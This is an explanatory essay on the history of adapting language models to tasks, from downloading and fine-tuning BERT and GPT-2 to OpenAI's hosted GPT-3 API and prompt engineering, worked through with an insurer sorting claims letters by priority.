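# From downloadable models to hosted ones: who controls how AI is adapted to tasks

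## Before 2020: downloading a model and fine-tuning it yourself

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next or fill a gap. It can write by repeatedly picking a likely next piece, and the same program can also sort documents, answer questions or translate. A general model rarely does a particular organisation's job well until someone adapts it by changing the model itself, the text that goes into it or the software around it. In 2018 and 2019 people usually did this by downloading a model and training it further on their own machines. From 2020 the companies with the strongest models mostly kept them on their own computers and sold access over the internet, and much of the control over adaptation passed from the user to the company.

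The learned part of a model is a long list of numbers called its weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, inspect it and change it. A checkpoint is a saved file of weights that someone can load and train further. Pretraining is the long and expensive round of training that sets the weights using a huge body of ordinary text. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on examples of a chosen task, such as letters labeled with the correct category. A prompt is the text a user gives to a finished model, including any instructions and examples, and it does not change the weights.

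An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's program send text to a model on the provider's computers and get text back. Customers use a hosted model through an API, without holding its weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that such a model is not necessarily open source, because its developers may withhold the training code and data.

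### What an insurer can do at each level of access

Suppose an insurer wants to sort incoming claims letters into high, medium and low priority, and has a few thousand old letters that its clerks have already sorted. *A survey on natural language processing (nlp) and applications in insurance* (2020) reports that SCOR, a reinsurer, used a score based partly on claims text to set the same three priorities, so that its managers could investigate complex cases while regular claims went to automatic payment. *Actuarial Applications of Natural Language Processing Using Transformers* (Troxler and Schelldorfer, 2022) works through similar tasks with car accident descriptions of about 400 words each and with short property claims.

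If the model returns only text, the insurer writes a prompt that describes the categories, adds a letter, and gets back a word such as "medium". The insurer can reword the instructions, paste in a few letters with the correct answers, and check the answers from each wording against the clerks' decisions. The answer doesn't show how close the model was to choosing another category. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes evaluation from text alone as possible but limited and noisy.

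Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next pieces of text. For a letter about a house fire, a model might give "high" a probability of 0.97, a log-probability of about −0.03. For a letter about a leaking roof, it might give "high" 0.52 and "medium" 0.45, or −0.65 and −0.80. The text output is "high" for both letters, but with the numbers the insurer can send the leaking-roof letter to a clerk, and can adjust the cut-off for doing so until the workload and error rate are both tolerable. The same 2026 paper warns that few providers supply these figures, and that their methods for calculating them are neither transparent nor deterministic.

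In hosted fine-tuning, the insurer uploads its sorted letters, the provider trains a version of the model on them, and the insurer calls that version through the API. Thousands of examples can teach the model distinctions that nobody managed to put into instructions, such as the insurer's habit of treating water damage as urgent in winter. The insurer picks the examples, while the provider keeps the weights and runs the training. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides access at about the same point. It classifies fine-tuning on custom data as "grey-box" access, along with log-probabilities, and choosing a custom loss function, the formula that measures error during training, as full "white-box" access.

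With the full weights, the insurer can do all the work on its own computers, without sending the claimants' letters elsewhere. It can train the model by any method and replace the last layer with one that outputs only the three categories. It can also trace which words drove a decision. Troxler and Schelldorfer do this with integrated gradients, a technique that requires access to the model's internal calculations.

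The insurer then has to find the hardware and the staff. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places releases on a six-step scale from fully closed to fully open, and notes that ordinary consumer machines are unlikely to run large models even when the download is free. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues more generally that access depends not only on availability but also on resources, how usable the system is, and how useful it is for the purpose.

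### Four powers

"Control of adaptation" lumps together four powers, and different parties can hold them.

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour for every request that follows, whereas a prompt changes it for a single request.

Choosing the version becomes important once the insurer has measured the model's performance. If its tests show that the model misses three urgent letters in a hundred, that figure applies only to the weights it tested, and a replacement may do better or worse. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2023) describes providers that often replace older hosted models with newer ones, possibly with little notice, after which nobody outside the provider can test the old model again.

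The provider of a hosted model can enforce rules on its use by tracking what customers do, limiting how fast they send requests, and cutting them off. The developer of a downloadable model has only a licence. For example, the licence for BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built together, prohibits certain harmful uses, but the model's makers cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machine.

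The insurer keeps the result if its letter-sorter still works after the contract ends or the provider closes the service. The insurer can easily keep its prompt, but it wrote and tested that prompt for a model that may no longer exist.

| Access | Changing behaviour | Choosing the version | Deciding on uses | Keeping the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text output only | By prompt | Insurer picks from what the provider still serves | Provider | Prompts only |
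| Text and log-probabilities | By prompt, with cut-offs for doubtful letters | Same | Provider | Prompts and cut-offs |
| Hosted fine-tuning | By prompt and training examples | Same | Provider | Insurer keeps its letters, provider keeps the tuned weights |
| Full weights | Any method the hardware can carry | Insurer | Insurer, within the licence | Insurer keeps the checkpoint |

In 2018 and 2019, an insurer with one decent graphics card could have downloaded models close to the best in existence and fine-tuned them itself.

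### ULMFiT and BERT

At the start of 2018, most neural networks for text were still trained from scratch. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) wrote that these models needed large datasets and days of training, and at most reused pretrained representations of words. Researchers working on images had long been fine-tuning networks that others had pretrained. Attempts to do the same with language had mostly failed, and Howard and Ruder blamed the training methods. The models overfitted small datasets and lost what they had learned in pretraining, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

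Their method, ULMFiT, had three stages. They first pretrained a language model on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words. They then trained it further, still at predicting words, on text from the target task. For the insurer, that text would be its whole archive of letters, sorted or not. Finally, they put a classifier on top and trained it on the labelled examples. To protect what the model had learned, they made the lower layers change more slowly, dividing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) by 2.6 at every layer down. In the last stage, they also added layers to the training one at a time, starting from the top.

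With 100 labelled film reviews, Howard and Ruder's fine-tuned model matched the accuracy of a model trained from scratch on ten times as many. When they also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on a hundred times as many labelled examples. The method cut the error rate by 18 to 24 percent on most of the six standard datasets they tested. A clerk could label a hundred letters in an afternoon, and Howard and Ruder put their pretrained weights and code online for anyone to use.

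Google's BERT followed in October. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, built it on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had introduced the year before. They pretrained it on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, hiding 15 percent of the word pieces and training the model to predict them from the text on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another. The smaller version had 110 million weights and took four days to pretrain on 4 Cloud TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. The larger had 340 million weights and took four days on 16. Most insurers could not have done this pretraining themselves, but they could skip it. On 2 November, Devlin and Chang (2018), in *Open Sourcing BERT*, announced that "anyone in the world" could now train a leading question-answering system in about 30 minutes on one Cloud TPU, or in a few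 hours on a single graphics processor.

For the insurer, the procedure would go like this with the smaller BERT.

1. Download the checkpoint, with its vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces and a file of settings.
2. Cut each letter into pieces from that vocabulary and put a special classification marker in front. BERT turns the marker into 768 numbers that stand for the letter as a whole. Trim the longest letters, because pretraining used at most 512 pieces at a time.
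3. Add an output layer. For three categories this is a grid of 3 by 768, so 2,304 new weights with random starting values, next to 110 million that pretraining has already set. Multiplying the letter's 768 numbers by the grid gives one score per category. The softmax function then raises e to each score and divides by the sum of the results, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
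4. Train on the sorted letters. The loss for each letter is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct category: 0.41 if the right answer had 0.67, and 2.41 if it had 0.09. Each adjustment moves all the weights, old and new, a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Devlin and colleagues recommend two to four passes through the data in batches of 16 or 32. With 3,000 letters, batches of 32 and three passes, that makes about 280 adjustments. Pretraining took a million.
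5. Try the result on letters that played no part in the training, repeat with a few learning rates, and save the best checkpoint. The larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, and its makers simply ran the training several times and kept the best run.

A few thousand letters is a realistic amount of training data. One of the paper's test tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another, had only 2,500 training examples. The larger BERT scored 70.1 on it, while OpenAI's first GPT model, fine-tuned in much the same way, scored 56.0. Devlin and colleagues estimated that anyone could reproduce all their results from the published checkpoint in at most an hour on one Cloud TPU.

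The BERT paper also describes leaving the model's weights unchanged and feeding its internal numbers into a small separate network. On a task of finding names in text, the best version of this came within 0.3 points of full fine-tuning. An insurer could save a good deal of computing this way, but it would still need the weights, because an interface that returns only text doesn't provide those internal numbers.

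Each task needed its own complete copy of the model. If the insurer also wanted to flag letters that mention an injury, it would train and store a second set of 110 million weights, about 440 megabytes at four bytes a weight. (LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights, later greatly reduced how much had to be trained and stored.) The insurer didn't need Google's continued permission to use either copy, because BERT came under the Apache licence, which, as La Malfa and colleagues explain, lets people use, modify, distribute and sell copies. So the insurer held all four powers. But Google had chosen the training text and the language, which was only English at first, so an insurer in Lyon or Osaka had to wait for somebody to pretrain a suitable model.

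However, the BERT paper also found that accuracy rose with model size, even on tasks with small datasets. On a set of 3,600 sentence pairs, accuracy rose from 79.8 percent with a 3-layer model to 87.8 percent with the 24-layer one. In 2018, the larger BERT already needed too much memory for a graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes to reproduce most of its published results. If bigger models made better starting points for fine-tuning, the best ones would eventually be too large for the insurer's computer.

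### The Hugging Face hub

Google had written BERT for TensorFlow, its own programming framework. Within days, researchers at the company Hugging Face had a version working in PyTorch, the main alternative. More models followed, each with its own code and conventions, and Hugging Face gathered them into one library. *Transformers* (Wolf, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes the library's design. Every model consists of a tokenizer that cuts text into pieces, a transformer that turns the pieces into numbers, and a head that turns the numbers into an answer for a given task. The same commands work for every model. If the insurer fitted a classification head to BERT and found the results disappointing, it could switch to a rival model by changing little more than a name.

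The library was accompanied by the Model Hub, a website for sharing checkpoints. Anyone could open an account and upload a tokenizer, transformer and head as a bundle. Each bundle got a name and a page, where the uploader could describe the training data and known biases. Other people could then load it with two lines of code. By mid-2020 the hub held 2,097 pretrained and fine-tuned models from users.

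Wolf and colleagues give some examples. The Allen Institute for AI used the hub to distribute SciBERT, which it had pretrained on biomedical papers. Plotly, a maker of data dashboards, wanted to summarise documents without training a model, so it found one on the hub that someone else had already fine-tuned for summaries and used that. Our insurer in Lyon could have started from FlauBERT, a BERT for French. None of them needed Google's permission. People could build on one another's adapted models as well as on the original, and every download created another copy that no one else could take back.

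### GPT-2's staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could write coherent paragraphs on most subjects. OpenAI released a small version for researchers but withheld the larger weights, the training code and the dataset. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, and the automatic production of abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model. It hoped to gain time for a discussion.

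Debate over OpenAI's decision to withhold the model began immediately. In the magazine The Gradient, a critic contrasted the decision with recently shared models such as ULMFiT and BERT, and asked OpenAI to publish. The Gradient also carried a defence, which argued that AI research could only progress sustainably if developers considered how people might misuse what they released. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, left open whether withholding the model was correct but criticised how OpenAI had done it. fast.ai, Howard's organisation, made the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), mainly because it thought that side had received little careful argument.

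OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months: 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (Its early posts counted the three smaller ones as 117, 345 and 762 million.) Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger versions. Some received the model under a non-commercial contract and others used a secure interface that returned samples of text, and the negotiations were long. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported the findings from the staged release and these studies. Most of them worked at OpenAI, so the company was largely assessing its own policy, although the researchers at Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute were outsiders.

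The researchers found very little actual misuse. They monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and found discussion of misusing GPT-2, which had declined by mid-May, but no code and no working scheme. The people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. The researchers concede that such a search would not have detected a government or a capable criminal group. Their evidence therefore covers only amateurs, over a few months, and mostly the smaller models.

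Middlebury's researchers collected four sets of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and fine-tuned GPT-2 on each, using the same procedure as the insurer. Each tuned model wrote consistent propaganda for its cause. Fine-tuning also made machine-written text harder to detect. A simple detector that relied on the original GPT-2's probabilities had recognised such text with 83 to 85 percent accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 76 percent when the generating model had been fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

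OpenAI made its best detector by downloading RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and fine-tuning it. The detector reached about 95 percent on text from the full model, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would need about 99.9 percent.

OpenAI published the full weights partly because the last increase in size seemed to add little danger. Cornell researchers had people rate the credibility of machine-written news on a ten-point scale, and the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said in November that the small final gain made it more inclined to release the full model. It also wanted to help people studying detection and to complete a staged release as a test case for others. Many of the uses it had seen, such as code completion and grammar correction, were plainly good.

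The replications are probably the strongest argument. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. A student in Munich had planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers, while students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy no longer worked as a release strategy, because motivated people could rebuild the model from what was already public. By then, withholding the last checkpoint mainly affected who would publish such a model first.

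Staging the release let OpenAI control only the timing, and each step was irreversible. After November, anyone could fine-tune GPT-2 on any text, keep the version they liked and share it, and OpenAI could neither see this nor stop it. If working spam tools had filled the forums in December, the company could not have recalled the model.

The 2019 report also warns about access through a public API. GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing template messages, and the report's authors expected this to give someone a reason to build a public API for synthetic text, which could make misuse possible for people with no technical skill. OpenAI opened its own API, for GPT-3, the following year. In a later submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it did so partly because an API made misuse easier to deal with.

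## The GPT-3 API of 2020: why the model was served and not released

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as the full GPT-2, but did not release the weights. On 11 June it launched its first commercial product, an API to the model, whose interface OpenAI (2020) described as "text in, text out". A customer's program sent a prompt, and GPT-3 continued it, following the prompt's pattern. GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples in the prompt, so customers could adapt it to many uses without changing the weights.

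In the launch post, OpenAI also offered customers training on small or large datasets of their own examples, or on feedback from their users. Hosted fine-tuning was therefore planned from the start, although OpenAI didn't make it widely available until 2021. OpenAI added that it was constantly upgrading its technology to keep users up to date, so it would also decide when the model changed.

Access began as a private beta with a waiting list, free for two months according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Reddit was exploring the model for content moderation. Other early users included Casetext, a legal technology company, and Latitude, which made the text game AI Dungeon. In *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, Vanian (2020) quoted OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman as saying developers would need "no machine learning expertise".

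By 18 September 2020, when OpenAI updated its launch post, every application had to pass OpenAI's production review before it went live. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how open-ended and how risky the application was, how the developer would deal with misuse, and who the end users would be. ITPro's report on the launch, *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’*, mentions that OpenAI would cut off harmful users but doesn't mention a review, so OpenAI may have added that requirement over the summer.

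OpenAI worried most about applications that let people produce large amounts of text from any prompt. It preferred designs that kept a person in the loop, limited the length or topic of the text, or filtered the output. The insurer's letter-sorter would probably have been approved, because it outputs only one of three words, clerks handle the letters afterwards, and no outsider writes the instructions. A writing tool for anonymous users would have been less likely to be approved. OpenAI also reserved the right to end access for harassment, deception, radicalisation, spam and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign), and for applications with too few safeguards against misuse by their own users.

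OpenAI gave three reasons for serving the models instead of releasing them. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Many of the models were so large that only big companies could run them. OpenAI could also respond if someone misused a hosted model.

### Revenue and the Microsoft licence

OpenAI needed money. TechTalks, a technology blog, cited an estimate that training GPT-3 would cost at least $4.6 million, and said that trial and error had probably multiplied the cost. In May 2019 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the organisation had never made any revenue and had no idea how it might. It had recently added a for-profit arm to its non-profit, which capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI wrote at the time that building a product would mean "changing our focus", and that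 it intended to license its technology instead. Eleven months later it launched the API as a commercial product. Altman told Vanian that OpenAI couldn't succeed in its mission without doing things like this.

Keeping the weights private protected that income. If OpenAI had published them, any cloud company could have run GPT-3 and sold access more cheaply, because it would not have had to recover the cost of training the model.

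On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would exclusively license GPT-3 for its own products and services. The same day OpenAI (2020) assured developers that the deal would not affect the API, which had by then attracted tens of thousands of applications. The word "exclusive" confused people, because OpenAI would keep selling access to others. A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that it meant "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model". An article in MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020), explained that Microsoft could embed, repurpose and modify the model as it pleased, while everybody else sent in text and got text back. Outside OpenAI, only Microsoft had anything like the freedom to modify GPT-3 that anyone with a graphics card had to modify BERT.

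The article sharply criticized OpenAI, which had promised to benefit humanity: "Now it's simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world." It also recalled an earlier suspicion that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 partly to keep the option of licensing it. That suspicion fits GPT-3 much better than GPT-2, because OpenAI published GPT-2's full weights in November 2019, four months after Microsoft's investment.

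TechTalks had predicted before the deal that Microsoft would probably get deeper access than other customers. It also noticed that OpenAI, which had warned loudly about the dangers of GPT-2, was much quieter about its far more capable successor. In July 2020, Altman tweeted that the "GPT-3 hype" was "way too much". TechTalks interpreted this as a company executive reassuring investors, which is a guess about motive, but agreed that most of what Altman said about the model's weaknesses was true.

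OpenAI's licence to Microsoft shows that it would share the model itself with a paying partner. OpenAI could still have been concerned about misuse, because a contract with one known company is much easier to enforce than a licence on a public download. But revenue is the only one of the three reasons that explains both the API and the Microsoft deal.

### Memory and the cost of serving

Computers usually store each weight of a large model in 2 bytes when running it, so GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes. A large processor in 2020 had 40 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least nine of them, and nine leave only 10 gigabytes for the rest of the calculation. VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3* reports that a rival with 178 billion weights takes more than 350 gigabytes just to store, far more than any single processor can hold.

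The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, takes 3 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary gaming card. An insurer could have bought that card for one project and reused it afterwards. Few insurers would have bought nine data-centre processors to run GPT-3, and somebody would have had to split the model across them and keep them working together. Fine-tuning GPT-3 would have taken several times as much memory, because the training program has to store both the weights and the adjustments it calculates for them.

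A provider needs the same amount of memory, but its customers can share it. A model like GPT-3 writes one piece of text at a time, and for each piece the processors must read all the weights from memory and multiply them by the numbers that represent the text so far. With only one request, the reading takes much longer than the multiplying. Suppose reading all 350 gigabytes across the nine processors takes 25 milliseconds. A lone customer then gets 40 pieces of text a second, and the processors' multiplying circuits are idle most of the time.

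Now suppose that requests from 30 customers arrive together. The processors read each weight once and apply it to all 30 before moving on. The reading still takes 25 milliseconds, but it now yields 30 pieces of text, or 1,200 a second, from the same machines. The cost of each piece falls to about a thirtieth. (The gain doesn't go on forever. Every request needs some working memory of its own, and with enough of them the multiplying becomes the slow part.)

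One of the 30 customers may be sorting claims letters while another writes scenes for a game. Both use the same weights, and only their prompts differ.

Separate fine-tuned copies lose this advantage. If ten customers each have a fully fine-tuned copy, the copies take up 3.5 terabytes and, at nine processors each, need 90 processors. A letter for the insurer's copy and a request for the game company's copy cannot share a reading of the weights, because the two copies have different weights. Each copy also has to be ready when nobody is using it. If the insurer receives 500 letters a day and each takes two seconds, its nine processors work for about 17 minutes a day and are idle the rest of the time. With models this large, the provider therefore had a strong financial reason to keep one set of weights for everyone and let customers adapt it by prompt.

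Most organisations could not have run GPT-3, as OpenAI said, so they would have wanted somebody to host it. That doesn't explain why OpenAI had to be the only host. It could have published the weights and sold a hosted service as well, leaving customers to choose between OpenAI, another host and their own machines. OpenAI also kept its smaller models behind the API, though it had written only that "many" of its models were very large. By 2022 other organisations were publishing models of about GPT-3's size, such as BLOOM, for anyone who could find the hardware.

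When OpenAI later discussed the 2020 decision, it left out the model's size and running costs. In its 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the US agency that was collecting views on open weights, it quoted what it had written in 2020 about revenue and misuse.

### Misuse, as OpenAI found it

With GPT-2, OpenAI could only watch internet forums for signs of misuse. The API sent users' requests to OpenAI's own computers, where the company could see them. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3.

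People often misused the model in ways OpenAI had not expected. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and for malicious software written with Codex, its programming model, but it also found people promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. As an early precaution, it had limited the length of each output, because past influence operations had relied on long misleading articles. When a pilot study relaxed this limit, OpenAI saw little effect on policy violations and came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater danger. It also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear policy.

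This is decent evidence that a provider can learn and change the rules after launch. If OpenAI had released GPT-3 with a built-in precaution that targeted the wrong thing, it could not have corrected the mistake. The evidence of how much harm the API prevented is weaker. OpenAI did its own count of misuse, gave no figure for what it had missed, and asked in the same post what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect.

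Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), some at OpenAI and others at Georgetown and Stanford, looked at the same question from the propagandist's side in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They point out that political actors increasingly hire outside firms to run their influence campaigns, and that some of these firms look like ordinary marketing companies. Such a firm has plenty of legitimate uses for a language model and would probably get access, because application reviewers rely on the applicant's own description of the intended use.

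Goldstein and colleagues also describe a field experiment in which researchers sent 7,132 American state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. On some topics the legislators answered the machine-written emails slightly less often, and on others there was no detectable difference. So the danger OpenAI had in mind was real enough, even if much of the misuse it caught was seedier.

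OpenAI's best example came later and concerned newer models. In the 2024 submission, OpenAI described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company. That is hard to dispute for those two models. But after losing their accounts, the hackers could still have switched to another model that they could download, and the submission doesn't establish how much losing access set them back.

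The provider can also cut people off for uses that are merely unwelcome. Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, later developed a general theory of "structured access" based on this kind of control.

### Who gained access

OpenAI hoped that the API would bring powerful models to smaller businesses, and it probably did. Nine months after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 applications, tens of thousands of developers, and an average output of 4.5 billion words a day. Many of the developers had no traditional background in AI or software engineering, and some told OpenAI that this was their first experience of programming or using an API.

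In one example from the same post, a company called Viable used GPT-3 to summarise customer feedback from surveys, support chats and reviews. In another, Algolia, which sells search technology, tested the model on 2.1 million news articles and found that GPT-3 answered complex questions four times more often than BERT did. OpenAI chose these success stories for its own publicity, but the comparison with BERT is still informative because Algolia could have downloaded BERT for free.

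OpenAI had also begun to automate some of the work of adaptation. The insurer could now supply its sorted letters to a "classifications endpoint", an address on the API for sorting text. For each new letter, the service found the closest matches among the old ones and added them to the prompt with the clerks' decisions, without any fine-tuning. OpenAI wrote that the results often matched those of the best fine-tuned models, though it gave no figures. For a firm without machine-learning staff, this was much less work than the five steps of fine-tuning BERT, and the firm could try it before buying any hardware.

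In March 2021, OpenAI was still reviewing every application, and it required developers to add safety measures such as rate limits, user identity checks or human oversight. It had set its content filter to be cautious, so the filter flagged a good deal of harmless text.

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI ended the waiting list for its API (OpenAI, 2021). Developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately, but OpenAI still reviewed applications before they went live. The same announcement expanded the list of forbidden content, which included text for political campaigns. OpenAI banned adult content because its system couldn't reliably tell harmful cases from acceptable ones, and said it hoped to allow some of the acceptable ones later.

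### AI21, Cohere and others

By then OpenAI had a competitor in AI21 Labs, a Tel Aviv company that launched a service in August 2021 built on Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a model with 178 billion weights. *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models* invited anyone to sign up and start immediately, three months before OpenAI dropped its waiting list. Customers could train a custom version on as few as 50 to 100 examples, and AI21 would serve it for their exclusive use. In its press release, AI21 Labs argued, as OpenAI had, that the cost of computing and a shortage of engineers had kept such models out of most developers' reach.

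AI21 made access easier for its customers but kept similar controls. According to VentureBeat, it limited how much text people could generate during the trial period, planned to review every request for a custom model by hand, and did not plan to release the source code. It declined to tell VentureBeat what it had done about racial, religious and gender bias. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington who had early access, found the model "fragile" and got it to produce antisemitic text from AI21's own preset scenarios. Without the weights, outsiders like Keyes could show that the model failed but had little means of finding out why and no way to repair it.

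Cohere also offered a large model through an API, and by the time Goldstein and colleagues surveyed the field in September 2022, both Cohere and OpenAI offered hosted fine-tuning. The Chinese companies Baidu and Inspur served their largest models through APIs too. DeepMind's Gopher, Google's PaLM and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion weights were fully private, and most of these labs had built them for research. An API with a waiting list and an application review was fairly open by comparison.

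With several providers available, the insurer could use another for its letters if one raised its prices or refused its application. It would have to test its prompts again, and the new provider would still hold the weights. When AI21 launched, Connor Leahy of EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, wondered whether anyone could run such services profitably amid fierce competition.

Whether the API widened access depends on the alternative. A small firm could have done nothing with GPT-3 as a 350-gigabyte download, but through the API it could build a product in an afternoon. A university group that had studied the internals of BERT could learn much less from GPT-3. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2024, when it listed the benefits of open weights as academic research on the internals of models, running models on one's own devices, and modifying them for one's own purposes. OpenAI's choice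 looks worst when compared with a GPT-3 that anyone could download and several companies hosted. Small firms would have had the same convenience, and customers who outgrew a hosted service could have moved the model elsewhere. OpenAI, however, would have lost much of its income from the model and all its power to shut out spammers.

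## Prompt engineering: adapting a model by writing its input

In June 2020 the essayist Gwern Branwen, who had earlier fine-tuned GPT-2 to write poetry, got access to GPT-3 but could not fine-tune it. The model was far too large, and OpenAI did not yet offer any training through its API. Branwen could change only the prompt, which turned out to be enough for poems. With a good prompt, Branwen had to read only three to five GPT-3 poems to find one worth showing, compared with 50 to 100 from GPT-2.

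Branwen called the new skill "prompt programming". GPT-3 continues a document, so the writer has to imagine that the desired text already exists and type its opening lines. When Branwen asked for literary parodies, GPT-3 kept producing reviews of famous novels, so Branwen wrote the first two or three sentences of a parody and GPT-3 continued it. Branwen also argued that a failed prompt proves little about a model, because another wording might succeed. This is a fair warning against hasty criticism, but it also makes claims about a model's abilities hard to refute. An insurer also can't benefit from an ability if nobody on its staff can write a prompt that elicits it.

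At first people shared such tricks mostly on blogs and social media. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) tried to turn them into a method. It also disputed the usual account of why examples in a prompt help. OpenAI had described GPT-3 as learning from the examples, but the paper argued that a handful of translated sentences cannot teach a model French, so the examples must mainly show which of its existing skills the user wants.

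They tested this on French-to-English translation, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. On Curie, one of OpenAI's mid-sized models, OpenAI's own prompt format scored 18.7 without examples and 27.9 with ten. A plainer format, which only put the French sentence between the labels "French:" and "English:", scored 33.3 without examples. Adding one example lowered that to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as the start of a story.

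This was a single task, and OpenAI had reported 38.3 with 64 examples. API limits prevented Reynolds and McDonell from repeating that test. When they repeated OpenAI's one-example test, they got 24.1, while OpenAI had reported 31.4. They could not find out why. OpenAI might have changed the API since, and it had not published Curie's size. With a downloaded checkpoint, they would at least have known which model they were testing.

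### A prompt for the claims letters

The insurer's first attempt might be a bare instruction.

> Sort this letter by priority: "Water has been coming through the bedroom ceiling since Sunday and now the light fitting is wet."

The original GPT-3 might have continued with another sentence of complaint, or with a second letter. Later models, which providers trained to follow instructions, would at least attempt the task. But the prompt doesn't define what the insurer means by priority, and a model may answer "urgent", a word the insurer's software doesn't recognise. So the insurer adds definitions.

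> An insurer sorts claims letters into high, medium and low. A letter is high if someone is hurt, the home is unsafe, or the damage is getting worse. It is medium if the damage is serious but stable, and low otherwise.

Definitions don't settle doubtful cases, such as whether a missing garage roof counts as serious. The clerks have already decided hundreds of cases like that, so the insurer pastes a few of their decisions into the prompt.

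> Letter: The storm took tiles off the garage. We have put a sheet over the hole. Priority: medium
>
> Letter: Hail cracked two panes in the greenhouse. Priority: low
>
> Letter: The kitchen caught fire last night and we are staying with my sister. Priority: high

The prompt then gives the new letter and ends with "Priority:", so that a label is the natural next word. The insurer also adds "Answer with one word: high, medium or low", and has its software reject any other reply.

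Some letters don't mention the most important fact until the fourth paragraph. The insurer can ask the model to reason about these before it chooses a label: "First list any injuries, hazards and continuing damage. Then give the priority on the last line." The model might now write that water is reaching an electrical fitting, and then "high". The model's own words become part of the text it is continuing, so the sentence about the fitting can change the label. If the prompt asks for the label first, the reasons come too late to affect it. The longer answer takes more time and costs more, and the software has to extract the label from the last line.

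All of this takes an hour or two and needs no training run. If a clerk objects to the definition of "low", the insurer can change it and see the effect on the next letter.

### The order of the examples

The insurer probably pasted in its three examples in no particular order. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed in *Calibrate Before Use* that the order can matter a great deal. They had a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights label film reviews as positive or negative. They drew ten random sets of four labelled reviews and measured the model's accuracy with each set in all 24 possible orders. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3 percent, barely better than chance, to 93.4 percent, close to the best result anyone had achieved on the task. Using sixteen examples instead of four did not eliminate the problem.

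Zhao and colleagues traced much of the variation to simple biases. GPT-3 tended to repeat labels that were frequent in the prompt, and especially labels near its end. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90 percent of new reviews negative. It also favoured words common in ordinary text. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent classes, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

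They corrected the bias by measuring it and dividing it out. Suppose the insurer replaces the new letter with "N/A", which contains no information, and the model still gives "high" a probability of 0.50, "medium" 0.30 and "low" 0.20. For a real letter, it gives 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. Dividing each figure by its "N/A" counterpart gives 0.90, 1.33 and 0.75, so the answer becomes "medium" instead of "high". The method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but customers can use it only if the provider returns probabilities as well as text.

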